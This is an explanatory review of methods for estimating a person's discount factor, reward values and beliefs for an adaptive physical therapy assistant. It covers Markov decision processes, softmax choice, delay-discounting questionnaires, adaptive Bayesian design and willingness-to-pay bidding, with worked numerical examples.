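# Estimating a person's discount factor, reward values and expectations from questionnaires, tasks and sensor data for an adaptive assistant

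## The decision model and the question of how to estimate it

An adaptive assistant is software that adjusts its behaviour to the person using it. A physical therapy app, for example, might send one patient a reminder and suggest an easier routine to another. To choose between these actions, the app needs some account of why a person skips exercises, because someone who dreads the pain needs different help from someone who expects no benefit.

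A decision model, a formal account of how a person chooses, can fill that gap. The models in this field treat the user as a planner who weighs an action's immediate downsides against its possible later benefits. The choice depends on how steeply delay shrinks a reward, how much the person values rewards and minds effort, and what they believe their actions achieve. Researchers cannot observe these quantities directly, so they infer them from questionnaires, short choice tasks, phone and wearable data, or records of the person's daily behaviour. Economists and computer scientists have both inferred preferences from behaviour, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at much the same mathematics from separate starting points.

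Such estimates would be useful for home exercise. *Tele-Rehabilitation and Tele-Diagnostics in Shoulder Disorders*, a review of remote care, cites estimates that 30–65% of patients with musculoskeletal conditions fail to complete their prescribed exercises. Morris, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Rehabilitation Engineering Research Center on Mobile Rehabilitation*, report that many studies put adherence at 50 to 70%, but they add that clinicians do not always intend patients to do every prescribed session. Some prescribe a high number in the hope that the patient will at least do something.

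### The parts of a Markov decision process

The usual decision model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The states are the situations a person can be in, such as how far they are from recovery. The actions are what they can do in each state. The rewards put a number, positive or negative, on outcomes and actions as the person values them; the negative value that the person attaches to performing the helpful action once is the burden. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. (The word "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier.)

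The fifth part is the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each time step of delay. With γ = 0.6 and a step of one day, a reward worth 10 today is worth 6 if it comes tomorrow and 3.6 if it comes the day after. A low γ means the person is impatient. Some computer scientists call γ a "discount rate", but psychologists use that term for a quantity that is high when a person is impatient.

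A policy is the rule that gives the person's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a state is the sum of all the rewards the person expects from there onwards, each shrunk by its delay. The best policy makes that sum as large as possible, and Bellman's equation ties the value V of one state to the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

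R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. The value of a state is the reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The expression in square brackets is the value of a single action, Q(s, a).

Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, assume only that people know their own decision problem subconsciously and choose as though they had solved it.

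### Two steps from recovery

*Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) contains a physical therapy problem small enough to solve by hand. A person needs two successful exercise sessions to recover and decides each day whether to exercise or quit. Each session carries a burden of 1, and the person believes it will succeed with probability p. After a failure, they have made no progress and face the same choice the next day. They receive a reward of G on the day of the second success. Quitting has a value of 0, so the person exercises whenever the value of doing so is above 0.

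It is easiest to begin near the end. Write V₁ for the value of exercising, day after day if necessary, from one step away:

V₁ = −1 + pG + γ(1 − p)V₁

The person pays the burden, wins G with probability p, and otherwise starts again tomorrow, one discount later. Solving for V₁ gives

V₁ = (pG − 1) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The denominator is always positive, so V₁ is above 0 exactly when **pG > 1**. This condition doesn't include the discount factor, because the burden and the possible payoff fall on the same day. An impatient person who is one session from recovery therefore makes the same choice as a patient one.

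Two steps away, a success brings no G yet. It brings only the chance to stand one step away tomorrow:

V₂ = −1 + γpV₁ + γ(1 − p)V₂

V₂ = (γpV₁ − 1) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

This is above 0 when γpV₁ exceeds 1. Putting in the expression for V₁ and multiplying out, the person exercises two steps away when

**γp²G > 1 − γ + 2γp**

The paper's default values are γ = 0.6, p = 0.6 and G = 10. One step away, pG is 6, well above 1, so the person exercises. Two steps away, the person also exercises, because the left side is 0.6 × 0.36 × 10 = 2.16 and the right side is 0.4 + 0.72 = 1.12. The value of being one step away is about 6.6, compared with 1.8 for two steps away, which fits the common experience that people feel more motivated as they get closer to a goal.

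How far would each quantity have to move, with the others at their defaults, before this person gave up? The two conditions give the answer:

| Quantity (default) | Quits two steps away if | Quits one step away if |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ (0.6) | below 0.29 | never |
| Believed chance of success p (0.6) | below 0.38 | below 0.10 |
| Worth of recovery G (10) | below 5.2 | below 1.7 |
| Burden (1) | above 1.9 | above 6 |

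At the start of the programme, halving the value of recovery or doubling the burden is enough to make a person quit, while the same person one step from the goal would carry on despite either change. The table also contains four different reasons for the same behaviour, which is the main difficulty in estimating any of them from behaviour alone.

### Belief and truth

In these conditions p is a transition belief, the probability that the person assigns to a session succeeding. It may be quite different from the true probability. *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the example of a person who believes the probability is 0.1 when it is really 0.7. With p = 0.1, the two-step comparison is 0.06 against 0.52, and the person quits. Even one step from recovery, pG is exactly 1, so the person has no reason to go on. With p = 0.7, the two-step comparison is 2.94 against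 1.24, and the person exercises. This person expects to need about twenty sessions to recover, when about three would be enough on average.

Quitting is the right choice given the belief. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) argue more generally in *More Than Irrational* that someone who acts optimally on a biased belief looks irrational to an observer who knows the facts. Their everyday example is a person who misremembers where they last had their phone and so looks for it in places that make no sense to anyone else.

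Many modellers assume that people's beliefs equal the actual probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. This is convenient because an analyst can then estimate p from the record of outcomes and, as Rawat and Rust explain, treat it as known. Nofshin and colleagues also assume that the person's view of the transitions is correct, and allow only the rewards and the discount factor to differ from what the goal requires. This seems a strong assumption for someone in the first week of therapy, who has had almost no sessions to learn from. If an app made it about the person in the example, it would set p to 0.7 and have to attribute their quitting to something else, perhaps a discount factor below 0.22 or a burden above 2.4. Either explanation would be wrong, because the person's only problem is pessimism.

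### From choices to parameters

So far the person follows the conditions to the letter. Real people exercise on some days and skip on others with nothing obvious having changed, and a model that allows no departures would fail at the first one. The standard repair is the softmax rule, which turns action values into probabilities:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions a′. The temperature τ sets the choice noise. When τ is near zero, the person almost always takes the action with the highest value; when it is very high, they choose at random. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, write the rule with an inverse temperature, β = 1/τ, and describe departures from the highest-value action as mistakes or exploration. Rawat and Rust set out the economists' explanation,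 in which the person knows things about the day that the observer does not, such as a bad night's sleep or a visitor at noon, and chooses the best action given that knowledge. The choice looks random only to the observer. A suitable assumption about how these hidden influences vary gives the same formula.

To describe daily records, the model also needs a milder option than quitting, which is to skip today and come back tomorrow. In the example, skipping has no immediate value and leaves the person two steps away, so it is worth 0.6 × 1.80 = 1.08, while exercising is worth 1.80. The two conditions still hold, because delaying a good outcome only reduces its value. With τ = 1, the softmax rule gives this person a 67% chance of exercising on any given day, compared with 41% for an otherwise identical person with γ = 0.2.

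Suppose the app logs exercise, skip, exercise over three days, while the person remains two steps away. The likelihood is the probability of those actions under given parameter values. Because each choice depends only on the current state, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of each choice, as in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). For γ = 0.6 it is 0.67 × 0.33 × 0.67, or about 0.15; for γ = 0.2 it is about 0.10. Over a long record, this product becomes too small for a computer to store, so analysts add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, as Wilson and Collins advise. Many then simply report the parameter values with the highest likelihood.

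Bayes' rule goes a step further and combines the likelihood with what the analyst thought beforehand:

P(parameters | data) = P(data | parameters) × P(parameters) / P(data)

The term P(parameters) is the prior, and the left-hand side is the posterior. If the app initially gave each value of γ equal probability, the three days raise the probability of γ = 0.6 from 50% to about 60%. The chance that a session succeeds depends on the shoulder and not on the person's patience, so it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of this update and cancels. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same simplification for rewards.

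Ten percentage points is a small gain for three days. Even that calculation made the problem easier than it is, because it treated the believed chance of success, the worth of recovery, the burden and the temperature as known, and allowed γ only two values.

### Where the question comes from

The 2022 paper did not face this problem, because it took the person's parameters as given. It examined how an assistant should respond to them, and its main result was that different impairments, such as short-sightedness or undue pessimism, call for different interventions. It closed by leaving open which questions, cognitive tasks or sensor readings could be used to estimate the parameters for a real user.

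Nofshin and colleagues defined the gap more precisely two years later. Their assistant has its own goals and possible actions specified in advance, and it observes the person's progress and whether they exercised. It has to infer the person's discount factor and rewards, and the true transition probabilities. Their model of the person is still simple, but it has eleven parameters and includes the possibility of losing progress or dropping out. A therapy app gets tens to hundreds of interactions before the person recovers or leaves, whereas learning algorithms in robotics may use thousands. A four-week programme with one exercise decision a day yields 28 yes-or-no observations from which to estimate the eleven parameters. *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Nofshin, 2025), a later summary of this line of work, still lists "How to learn the human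 model?" as one of three questions to address.

With so few observations, it makes sense to look for evidence beyond the exercise log. Questionnaires are the simplest source. In *Adherence to in-person and app-based exercise*, a trial analysis of 68 people with hip or knee osteoarthritis, self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to do something) was associated with better adherence, with an odds ratio of 3.2. Choice tasks, such as choosing between a small sum now and a larger one later, provide evidence about patience. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014) found that steep discounting of money accompanies several unhealthy behaviours. Passive sensing requires no effort from the user but may miss what matters most. In a simulated activity app in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026), the current passive signal cannot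 by itself reveal how committed the user is, but a survey can, so the app must decide each day whether to send one. Records of daily behaviour are the closest evidence of the decision itself. In a small frozen-shoulder trial, *Development, Usability, and Feasibility of a Pain-Stratified Smartphone-Based Home Intervention System*, the usage logs of five app users showed exercise on an average of 18 days out of 28. Such logs matter because, as Morris and colleagues report, patients' own accounts of their exercise are unreliable, though trackers add complexity that may itself put people off exercising. Some systems already combine sources. The health coach in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses survey answers about health literacy and self-efficacy as a prior and combines them with features of the conversation.

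## Measuring how a person discounts delayed rewards

Psychologists have more practice measuring patience than any other quantity in the decision model. They ask people to choose between a small sum now and a larger one later, and use the choices to estimate how quickly the larger sum loses value with delay. A physical therapy app could ask a new patient these questions before it has any exercise data. In the running example, an accurate estimate would be useful because the person two sessions from recovery gives up if their discount factor is below 0.29. But the questions yield a discount rate, k, rather than the MDP's γ, and interpreting k requires an assumption about the shape of discounting.

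### The shape of discounting

An MDP assumes exponential discounting. A reward of amount A that arrives after D days is worth

V = A × γ^D

today, so each extra day takes off the same percentage, whether the day is tomorrow or a month away. Psychologists generally prefer the hyperbolic function,

V = A / (1 + kD)

under which the early days cost the most. With k = 0.1 per day, waiting one day instead of none takes 9% off the value, while waiting 31 days instead of 30 takes off only 2.4%. A compromise is quasi-hyperbolic, or β-δ, discounting:

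V = A if the reward is immediate; V = β × δ^D × A if it is not

Here δ works just as γ does, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is a single markdown on everything that is not immediate. A low β means a strong present bias. (This β has nothing to do with the inverse temperature in the softmax rule.)

Suppose three impatient people, one of each kind, choose between $15 today and $35 in 13 days, and then make the same choice with 30 days added to both delays. The table shows each option's value to each person, in today's dollars.

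| Discounting | $15 now | $35 in 13 days | $15 in 30 days | $35 in 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 15.00 | 8.90 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.15 | 15.00 | 11.86 | 2.73 | 4.70 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.98 | 15.00 | 13.46 | 4.09 | 7.34 |

All three discounters choose the $15 today. The exponential discounter also prefers the $15 in the postponed version, because adding 30 days multiplies both values by the same number and cannot change their order. The other two prefer the $35, but if asked again a month later, they choose the $15, although only the date has changed. Economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal. The hyperbolic discounter in the table switches about three days before the $15 is due. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter, as Cheung (2024) explains, switches only once the smaller reward is available immediately.

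An exercise plan can fail in the same way. Suppose a session has a burden of 1 and a later benefit worth 1.8, and the patient has β = 0.5 and a δ close enough to 1 to ignore. On Sunday evening the burden and the benefit both lie in the future, so β halves both, and Monday's session is worth 0.5 × (−1 + 1.8) = 0.4. On Monday morning the burden is immediate, so β halves only the benefit, and the session is worth −1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = −0.1. The patient therefore skips a session they sincerely planned to do. An exponential discounter who plans to exercise on Monday does so unless something changes, so an app that assumes exponential discounting would have to attribute the skipped session to a new circumstance, such as a bad night's sleep.

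Under hyperbolic discounting, a person's choices also depend on whether they make them singly or in bundles. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person with k = 0.003, who prefers $450 now to $900 in a year because the delayed $900 is worth only about $430 to them. If each sum is split into three yearly instalments and one decision settles the whole series, the larger, later series is worth $307 to them and the smaller, sooner one $269, so they choose to wait. In the study's sample of 302 smokers, bundling raised the value that people put on delayed gains. A therapy app might apply this by having the patient decide on a week of sessions at once.

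According to *How to measure time preferences*, an experimental comparison of methods, the exponential and hyperbolic models often give highly correlated results, and the hyperbolic model often fits the data somewhat better. The tasks below all assume the hyperbolic model, so an assistant that plans with γ must first convert k to γ, which is itself a problem.

### The Monetary Choice Questionnaire

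The most widely used paper test has 27 questions, each a choice between money now and more money later. In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999) gave such choices to 56 people addicted to heroin and 60 others of similar age. The immediate sums ran from $11 to $80 and the delays from a week to six months. On average, the heroin users' discount rates were twice those of the other group.

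One of the questions, which Felton, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage*, give as their example, is the choice between $15 today and $35 in 13 days. Someone who finds the two equally attractive has a k that satisfies 15 = 35 / (1 + 13k). Rearranging,

k = (35 − 15) / (15 × 13) = 20 / 195 = **0.103 per day**

A person who takes the $15 therefore has a k above 0.103, and one who waits has a k below it. Every question has a threshold like this, and scoring means finding the k at which the person's answers switch between the immediate and delayed rewards.

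The 27 questions use nine dividing values of k, from 0.00016 to 0.25, with three questions at each. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* lists the three at 0.006. A person who waits gets $25 after 53 days instead of $19 today, $55 after 62 days instead of $40, or $75 after 61 days instead of $55. If a patient chooses $69 now over $85 in 91 days, their k is above 0.0025. If they also choose $75 in 61 days over $55 now, it is below 0.006. Their score is the geometric mean of these two values, √(0.0025 × 0.006) = 0.0039. A geometric mean is suitable because each dividing value is roughly two and a half times the one before.

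A person's answers often contradict each other. *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, a manual page for the clinical testing package CamCOPS, describes how to score them. The scorer counts how many of the person's answers each candidate k predicts and keeps the k that predicts the most, or the geometric mean if several tie. Logistic regression is another option, but it can return a negative k for an inconsistent person, which makes no sense. Researchers commonly score the small, medium and large rewards separately and then combine the results, as in *Self-reported history of head injury is associated with cognitive impulsivity*. Some exclude anyone whose answers are less than 80% consistent.

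It may be enough to use the proportion of questions on which someone chose to wait, without calculating k. In *Addictive use of digital devices in young children*, this proportion had a correlation of −0.98 with the logarithm of k. The test is also easy to give to many people. *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* (Rabinowitz, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) drew on a genetic study of 134,935 people who had filled it in online.

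However, a fixed list wastes questions. Once someone has turned down $35 in 13 days, asking whether they would wait 117 days to turn $54 into $55 adds little information. The list also can't distinguish between rates beyond either end of its range. A patient who takes the immediate money every time scores 0.25, whether their real rate is 0.3 or 3.

### Five or six questions

Koffarnus and Bickel (2014), in *A 5-trial adjusting delay discounting task*, cut the test to under a minute by using each answer to set the next delay. Every question offers the same two sums, one now or twice as much later, for instance $5 or $10. In Borchert's (2018) software version, the first delay is three weeks, the sixteenth in an ordered list. If the person takes the $5, the program moves eight places down the list, to one day, and if they would wait, it moves eight places up, to two years. The next moves are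 four places, then two, then one.

To someone with k = 0.103, $10 in three weeks is worth $3.16, so they take the $5. The program then offers $10 in one day, which is worth $9.07 to them, so they wait. The program moves up four places to a delay of four days, where the $10 is worth $7.08, and they wait again. The last two questions narrow the range between four days and three weeks.

The ED50, short for "effective delay 50%", is the delay at which a reward loses half its value, so that $10 is worth $5. Substituting this delay into the hyperbola gives A/2 = A / (1 + k × ED50), so k × ED50 = 1 and **k = 1/ED50**. For k = 0.103, the ED50 is 9.7 days.

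Five either-or answers can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 values, which in this task run from an hour to 25 years. A newer version with a sixth question distinguishes 64. Its range depends on the list of delays. Stein and colleagues used a list from 4 seconds to 90 years, while King, Rockwell and colleagues (2026) used one from about 26 seconds to 52 years in *Examining relationships between delay and probability discounting and perceived stress*.

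Koffarnus and Bickel found that 111 students' discount rates from the five-question task were similar to, and correlated with, their rates from a much longer task. The quick task also reproduced several known patterns, including the tendency to discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. King and colleagues found the same tendency in 222 Americans with household incomes of at least $100,000. The average ln k was −4.47 for $100, an ED50 of about 87 days, and −5.99 for $10,000, an ED50 of about 400 days. This is a problem for a therapy app, because nobody knows what sum of money is equivalent to regaining the use of a shoulder.

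Because the task is so short, it also can't fully correct a mistake on the first question. If a patient means to take the $5 but taps the wrong button, the program jumps eight places up. The remaining moves add up to only seven, so it can't get back to three weeks, even if the patient answers every later question carefully.

### Letting the model choose the offer

Adaptive design copes with slips because it treats every answer as evidence and none as final. The program keeps a table of candidate pairs, each consisting of a discount rate k and a temperature τ for the choice noise, with a probability for every pair. It then works through a loop:

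1. Start with a prior, such as equal probability for every pair.
2. For each offer on the menu, calculate how much the answer would reduce the uncertainty about k and τ on average.
3. Show the person the offer with the largest expected reduction.
4. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, treat the posterior as the new prior and go back to step 2. Stop after a set number of questions, or when the estimate has settled.

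The quantity in step 2 is the expected information gain:

Gain(offer) = H(answer) − average over all pairs of H(answer given k and τ)

H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For an either-or answer, it runs from 0 bits, when the answer is certain, to 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. The best offer is one where the program cannot predict the answer now but could given the person's k and τ.

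A cut-down version with two possible values of k, 0.01 and 0.1, and two temperatures, 2 and 10, is small enough to work by hand. All four pairs start at 25%. The later reward is $35 in 13 days, worth $30.97 to a person with the lower k and $15.22 to one with the higher. The softmax rule gives the chance of waiting as

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp((V_now − V_later)/τ))

and the program has three immediate sums to choose from. In each cell below, the chance for τ = 2 comes before the chance for τ = 10.

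| Sum offered now | Chance of waiting if k = 0.01 | Chance of waiting if k = 0.1 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 1.00 or 0.83 | 0.53 or 0.51 | 0.20 bits |
| $23 | 0.98 or 0.69 | 0.02 or 0.31 | 0.48 bits |
| $34 | 0.18 or 0.42 | 0.00 or 0.13 | 0.13 bits |

The questionnaire's $15 offer is a poor choice because an impatient person would accept it about half the time, and $34 is a poor choice because nearly everyone would accept it. The program therefore offers $23, and the patient takes it. The program then multiplies each pair's prior by the chance of that answer and rescales the results, which raises the probability that k is 0.1 from 50% to about 84%. With a finer grid of candidates, the program would make a less generous offer next to find out how impatient this person is.

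The probability that τ is 10 stays at 50% after a single answer, because noise shows up as contradictions between answers.

### How well it works

Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, compared adaptive design with a staircase, a more traditional task. For each of seven delays, from a week to ten years, the staircase starts with a choice between $400 now and $800 later. The immediate sum then changes by $200 after the first answer, $100 after the second, $50 after the third and so on, each time making the rejected option more attractive. The adaptive version also offers $800 later, but an algorithm picks both the delay and the immediate sum. All the rewards were hypothetical.

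Fifty-eight students at Ohio State University did each task twice on one visit and twice more about a month later, with 42 questions each time. Thirty-five people in treatment for substance use disorders did the same on a single visit. Another 808 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, did two adaptive sessions of 20 questions back to back, without the staircase.

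| Group | Task | Highest test-retest reliability within a visit | Questions needed to reach 0.9 | Uncertainty in ln k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first visit | Adaptive | 0.961 | 7 | 0.122 |
| | Staircase | 0.903 | more than 42 | 0.413 |
| Students, second visit | Adaptive | 0.982 | 6 | 0.098 |
| | Staircase | 0.946 | 39 | 0.537 |
| Patients | Adaptive | 0.973 | 11 | 0.073 |
| | Staircase | 0.892 | 27 | 0.371 |
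| Online workers | Adaptive | 0.965 | 11 | 0.339 |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the posterior for one person. With a value of 0.122, the true k is probably within about 13% of the estimate, and with 0.413, within about 50%. Ten to twenty adaptive questions, including practice, took under one to two minutes.

These figures are excellent, but they are partly this high because of how the team calculated them. The reliability of 0.96 compares two sessions a few minutes apart. Across the month between visits, the reliability of the students' adaptive scores settled at around 0.8, which is a better guide for an app that asks once and then relies on the answer for weeks. Ahn and colleagues also excluded people whose estimates were unusually uncertain, including 71 of the online workers, but an app can't exclude such users. On their first visit, the students needed 24 questions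 to reach a reliability of 0.95, more than the 10 to 20 given in the paper's summary.

The two tasks also gave somewhat different estimates for the same people. Among the students, the correlation between the adaptive k and the staircase k ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. The researchers attribute the differences to noise in the staircase estimates, which is plausible because their posteriors are much wider, but they acknowledge that no one's true discount rate is known. In the adaptive task, estimates of choice noise were much less repeatable than estimates of k, and the researchers say they have no satisfying explanation. This may be partly because people who choose consistently give the program few contradictory choices from which to estimate noise.

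The method can be tiresome for the person answering. The most informative questions are often the hardest because they are close to the point of indifference, and once the algorithm has found that point, it tends to repeat nearly the same question. The team added easy questions to give people a break from these. The limits of the table of candidates also matter. For the first 15 patients, the program allowed no k above 0.1, but some patients reached that limit, so the team raised it to 1. The program also assumes that discounting is hyperbolic. If a patient is actually present-biased in the β-δ sense, it will choose questions suited to fitting a hyperbola, which is the wrong curve for that patient.

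### On the phone

In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, Luken, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024) replaced either-or choices with a slider. In seven questions, people set how long they would wait, up to 52 weeks, to get $100 instead of a smaller sum today. In seven others, they set how much they would take today instead of $100 after a delay ranging from a day to a year. Each setting is an indifference point, so one answer is enough to calculate k. A person who would wait up to ten weeks for $100 instead of taking $50 today has an ED50 of 70 days and a k of 0.014.

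Ninety-seven adults did both sets twice, about six months apart. Responses to the time questions were stable, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two occasions, but responses to the money questions were not. The paper's abstract gives 0.66 for the money questions, but its table of correlations gives 0.42 and lists 0.66 as the correlation between the time and money questions on the first occasion, so 0.42 is probably correct. The time questions also agreed much better than the money questions with a short version of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire (0.76 against 0.57 on the first occasion). Luken and colleagues suggest that people know from experience how long they can wait for things, but few have ever had to decide how much money a month's wait is worth to them.

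They conclude that one or two time questions are enough, because a single question picked at random had a correlation of 0.94 with the whole set. This test favors a high correlation, since the set includes that question and each person answers everything in one sitting. The team dropped a question about how long people would wait for $100 instead of $99, because the answers were only weakly related to people's other answers.

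Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid and reliable computational markers of decision-making for predicting daily smoking behavior*, have since used adaptive design in daily phone tasks. They followed 79 people through a smoking cessation programme of five to six weeks in Seoul. An app gave them 20 adaptive questions about delayed money and a second task about gambles once a day, and asked about mood, stress and craving three times a day. People supplied about 23 days of data on average, which is respectable for such a demanding schedule but leaves many days without data.

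The daily k did not help predict how much someone would smoke the next day, but people with a low k in the first week were more likely to have quit by the end. A model that used the first week's task results to predict quitting reached an AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). However, it also used other facts, such as how long people had smoked and how often they came to the clinic, and only 19 people quit. Still, if exercise is anything like smoking, a therapy app would do better to measure patience carefully in the first week than to ask about it every morning.

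### Money and imaginary money

All of these tasks measure how people discount money, but in economic theory people discount utility, the satisfaction they get from money. *Measuring Time Preferences*, by Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, notes that experimenters turned to money because utility is hard to hand out. The substitution is harmless only if utility rises linearly with the amount of money. If the first $15 gives someone more utility than the next $15, the estimate of k will be too high.

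The distortion can be large. Suppose satisfaction grows with the square root of the sum. If a person is indifferent between $15 today and $35 in 13 days, then √15 = √35 / (1 + 13k), and k is 0.041. The usual scoring gives 0.103, about two and a half times too high. In the adjusting-delay tasks, the same curve changes k = 1/ED50 into k = 0.41/ED50. If everyone had that curve, the scores would still rank people correctly by impatience, which is enough for many psychological studies. But people's curves differ, so the ranking can be wrong too, and a decision model uses the value of k itself.

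One remedy is to estimate the curve too, from choices between gambles. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study made such choices every day, and the model for their gambling task raises each sum of money to a power, α, which is below 1 for people who dislike risk. The model for their discounting task uses the plain sums, although the team could have used the gambling data to correct for the curve. Another remedy is to keep the prize fixed and vary the chance of winning it, for example by offering a 15% chance of $100 today or a 35% chance in 13 days. The satisfaction from $100 is then the same in both options and cancels out, whatever the curve. However, the researcher has to assume that a 35% chance feels exactly 35/15 times as good as a 15% chance, which is also doubtful.

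Another criticism is that most of the money is hypothetical, so people can choose the delayed reward without having to wait for it. Some researchers use a lottery to give participants a chance of receiving what they choose. In the heroin study, participants had a 1-in-6 chance of winning the reward they had chosen on one randomly selected question. In *Spontaneous neural activity in the three principal networks underlying delay discounting*, researchers told 310 students that they would receive what they had chosen on one of the 27 questions, drawn at random. Other researchers check attention. King and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer the smaller or the larger sum if both came now, and excluded the ten out of 247 who failed this check or a similar one on the gambling questions.

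The main defence of using hypothetical rewards, given in *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors*, is that earlier research found similar discount rates for real and hypothetical rewards. This is good evidence for sums a laboratory can afford to pay and delays it can wait out. It has little bearing on $800 in ten years or an ED50 of 52 years, which no one has the budget or time to check. Even when a group's rates are similar for both kinds of reward, individual patients might answer quite differently if the money were real.

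## Measuring what rewards and effort are worth to a person

A discount rate describes how quickly recovery loses value with delay, but not how much the patient would value immediate recovery or how much they dislike the exercises. In the running example, a patient two sessions from recovery gives up if recovery is worth less than 5.2 times the burden of a session. Neither the value of recovery nor the burden of a session has a natural unit, so researchers infer both from ratings, choices and prices.

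### From answers to values

Ratings are the quickest to collect. A patient might rate the unpleasantness of a session at 7 out of 10 and the pleasantness of a working shoulder at 9, but the difference means little because the two scales may not share the same units. Choices are more useful because they make the patient weigh one thing against another.

For two options, A and B, the softmax rule becomes the logit formula:

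P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)/τ))

Rearranging it turns choices into values:

V_A − V_B = τ × ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A)))

Suppose a patient can do either a stretching or a strengthening routine and picks stretching on eight days out of ten. The natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.39, so stretching is worth 1.39τ more to them than strengthening. With many options, a program fits all the values at once, again by finding those that make the observed choices most likely.

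Choices reveal only differences in value, since adding 5 to the value of every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The analyst therefore has to assume one value, and the running example sets the immediate value of skipping to 0. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption matters. If it is wrong, perhaps because the patient looks forward to a free evening, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still predict badly when circumstances change.

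Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, fitted one model to people's ratings and choices. Participants rated descriptions of 24 everyday efforts (such as walking up five flights of stairs), 24 punishments and 24 rewards. They also made 144 choices between items of the same kind and accepted or declined 144 trade-offs, such as making a certain effort to get a certain reward. In the model, each item has one hidden value that determines both its rating and the choices about it. Only the trade-offs compare effort with reward directly, so they most resemble the decisions a patient makes each day.

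Among the 67 people in the analysis, the model reproduced 96% of the choices between similar items and 87% of the answers to trade-offs, with both possible answers weighted equally. The hidden values predicted held-out choices better than the ratings alone did, although the advantage for choices between two efforts could have been due to chance. Over four weeks, reliability was 0.53 for a person's average effort value and 0.69 for their average reward value. This is moderate reliability for a procedure with 288 choices, which few patients would complete. An average over 24 efforts is also a poor guide to the burden of one particular set of shoulder exercises.

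### The scale problem

Another limitation of choices affects the size of the values. The table shows three versions of the patient who is two sessions from recovery. In all three, γ = 0.6 and the patient believes the chance of success is 0.6.

| Burden | Worth of recovery | Temperature τ | Value of exercising | Value of skipping today | Chance of exercising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.08 | 67% |
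| 2 | 20 | 2 | 3.60 | 2.16 | 67% |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 7.20 | 4.32 | 67% |

Doubling every reward doubles the gap between the two values, but doubling the choice noise as well cancels the effect. The three patients would therefore produce identical records on average, however long the app collected data. An app can estimate the ratio of rewards to noise, but not either one alone. If the rewards doubled and τ stayed at 1, the chance of exercising would rise to 81%, but the app's data would not show whether the patient now cared more about the rewards or chose more consistently.

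Jaffré and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their model. They simulated 1,000 people with known parameters and then tried to recover those parameters. For the slope that sets how consistently people choose between similar items (the equivalent of 1/τ), the correlation between true and recovered values was only 0.04. The correlations were much higher for the average values of efforts (0.89) and rewards (0.91), partly because the model starts from a prior that places these averages near the middle of the rating scale.

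The usual fix is to set the value of one outcome. If a dollar is worth exactly 1, every other value is measured in dollars, and so is the noise, or temperature, τ. Suppose a patient is indifferent between two options when one of them pays $8. If lowering that payment to $4 makes them choose the other option 73% of the time, τ is $4; if they choose it 98% of the time, τ is $1. This estimate comes from choices in the task, though, and choices in daily life may be noisier. Jaffré and colleagues gave each of their tasks its own slope for a similar reason. An app can use the same dollar values for the exercise log, but should estimate τ separately there.

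A dollar is also worth more to some people than to others. This does not matter when an app predicts one patient's choices from that patient's own values, but it makes comparisons between patients doubtful.

### Bidding

Asking people what they would pay for something directly measures its value to them in money, but buyers who expect to pay their own bid have a reason to bid low. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure removes this reason by setting the price independently of the bid. In *The Fox and the Grapes*, participants stated the most they would pay for each of 44 snacks, up to €4. They then drew one snack at random and rolled dice to set its price, up to €3.99. Participants who had bid at least the price rolled bought the snack at that price, and the others bought nothing.

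If the snack is worth €2 to someone, their best bid is €2, whatever price the dice give. Bidding €3 instead changes the result only when the price falls between €2 and €3, and then they pay more than the snack is worth to them. Bidding €1 changes the result only when the price falls between €1 and €2, and then they miss the chance to buy the snack for less than it is worth to them.

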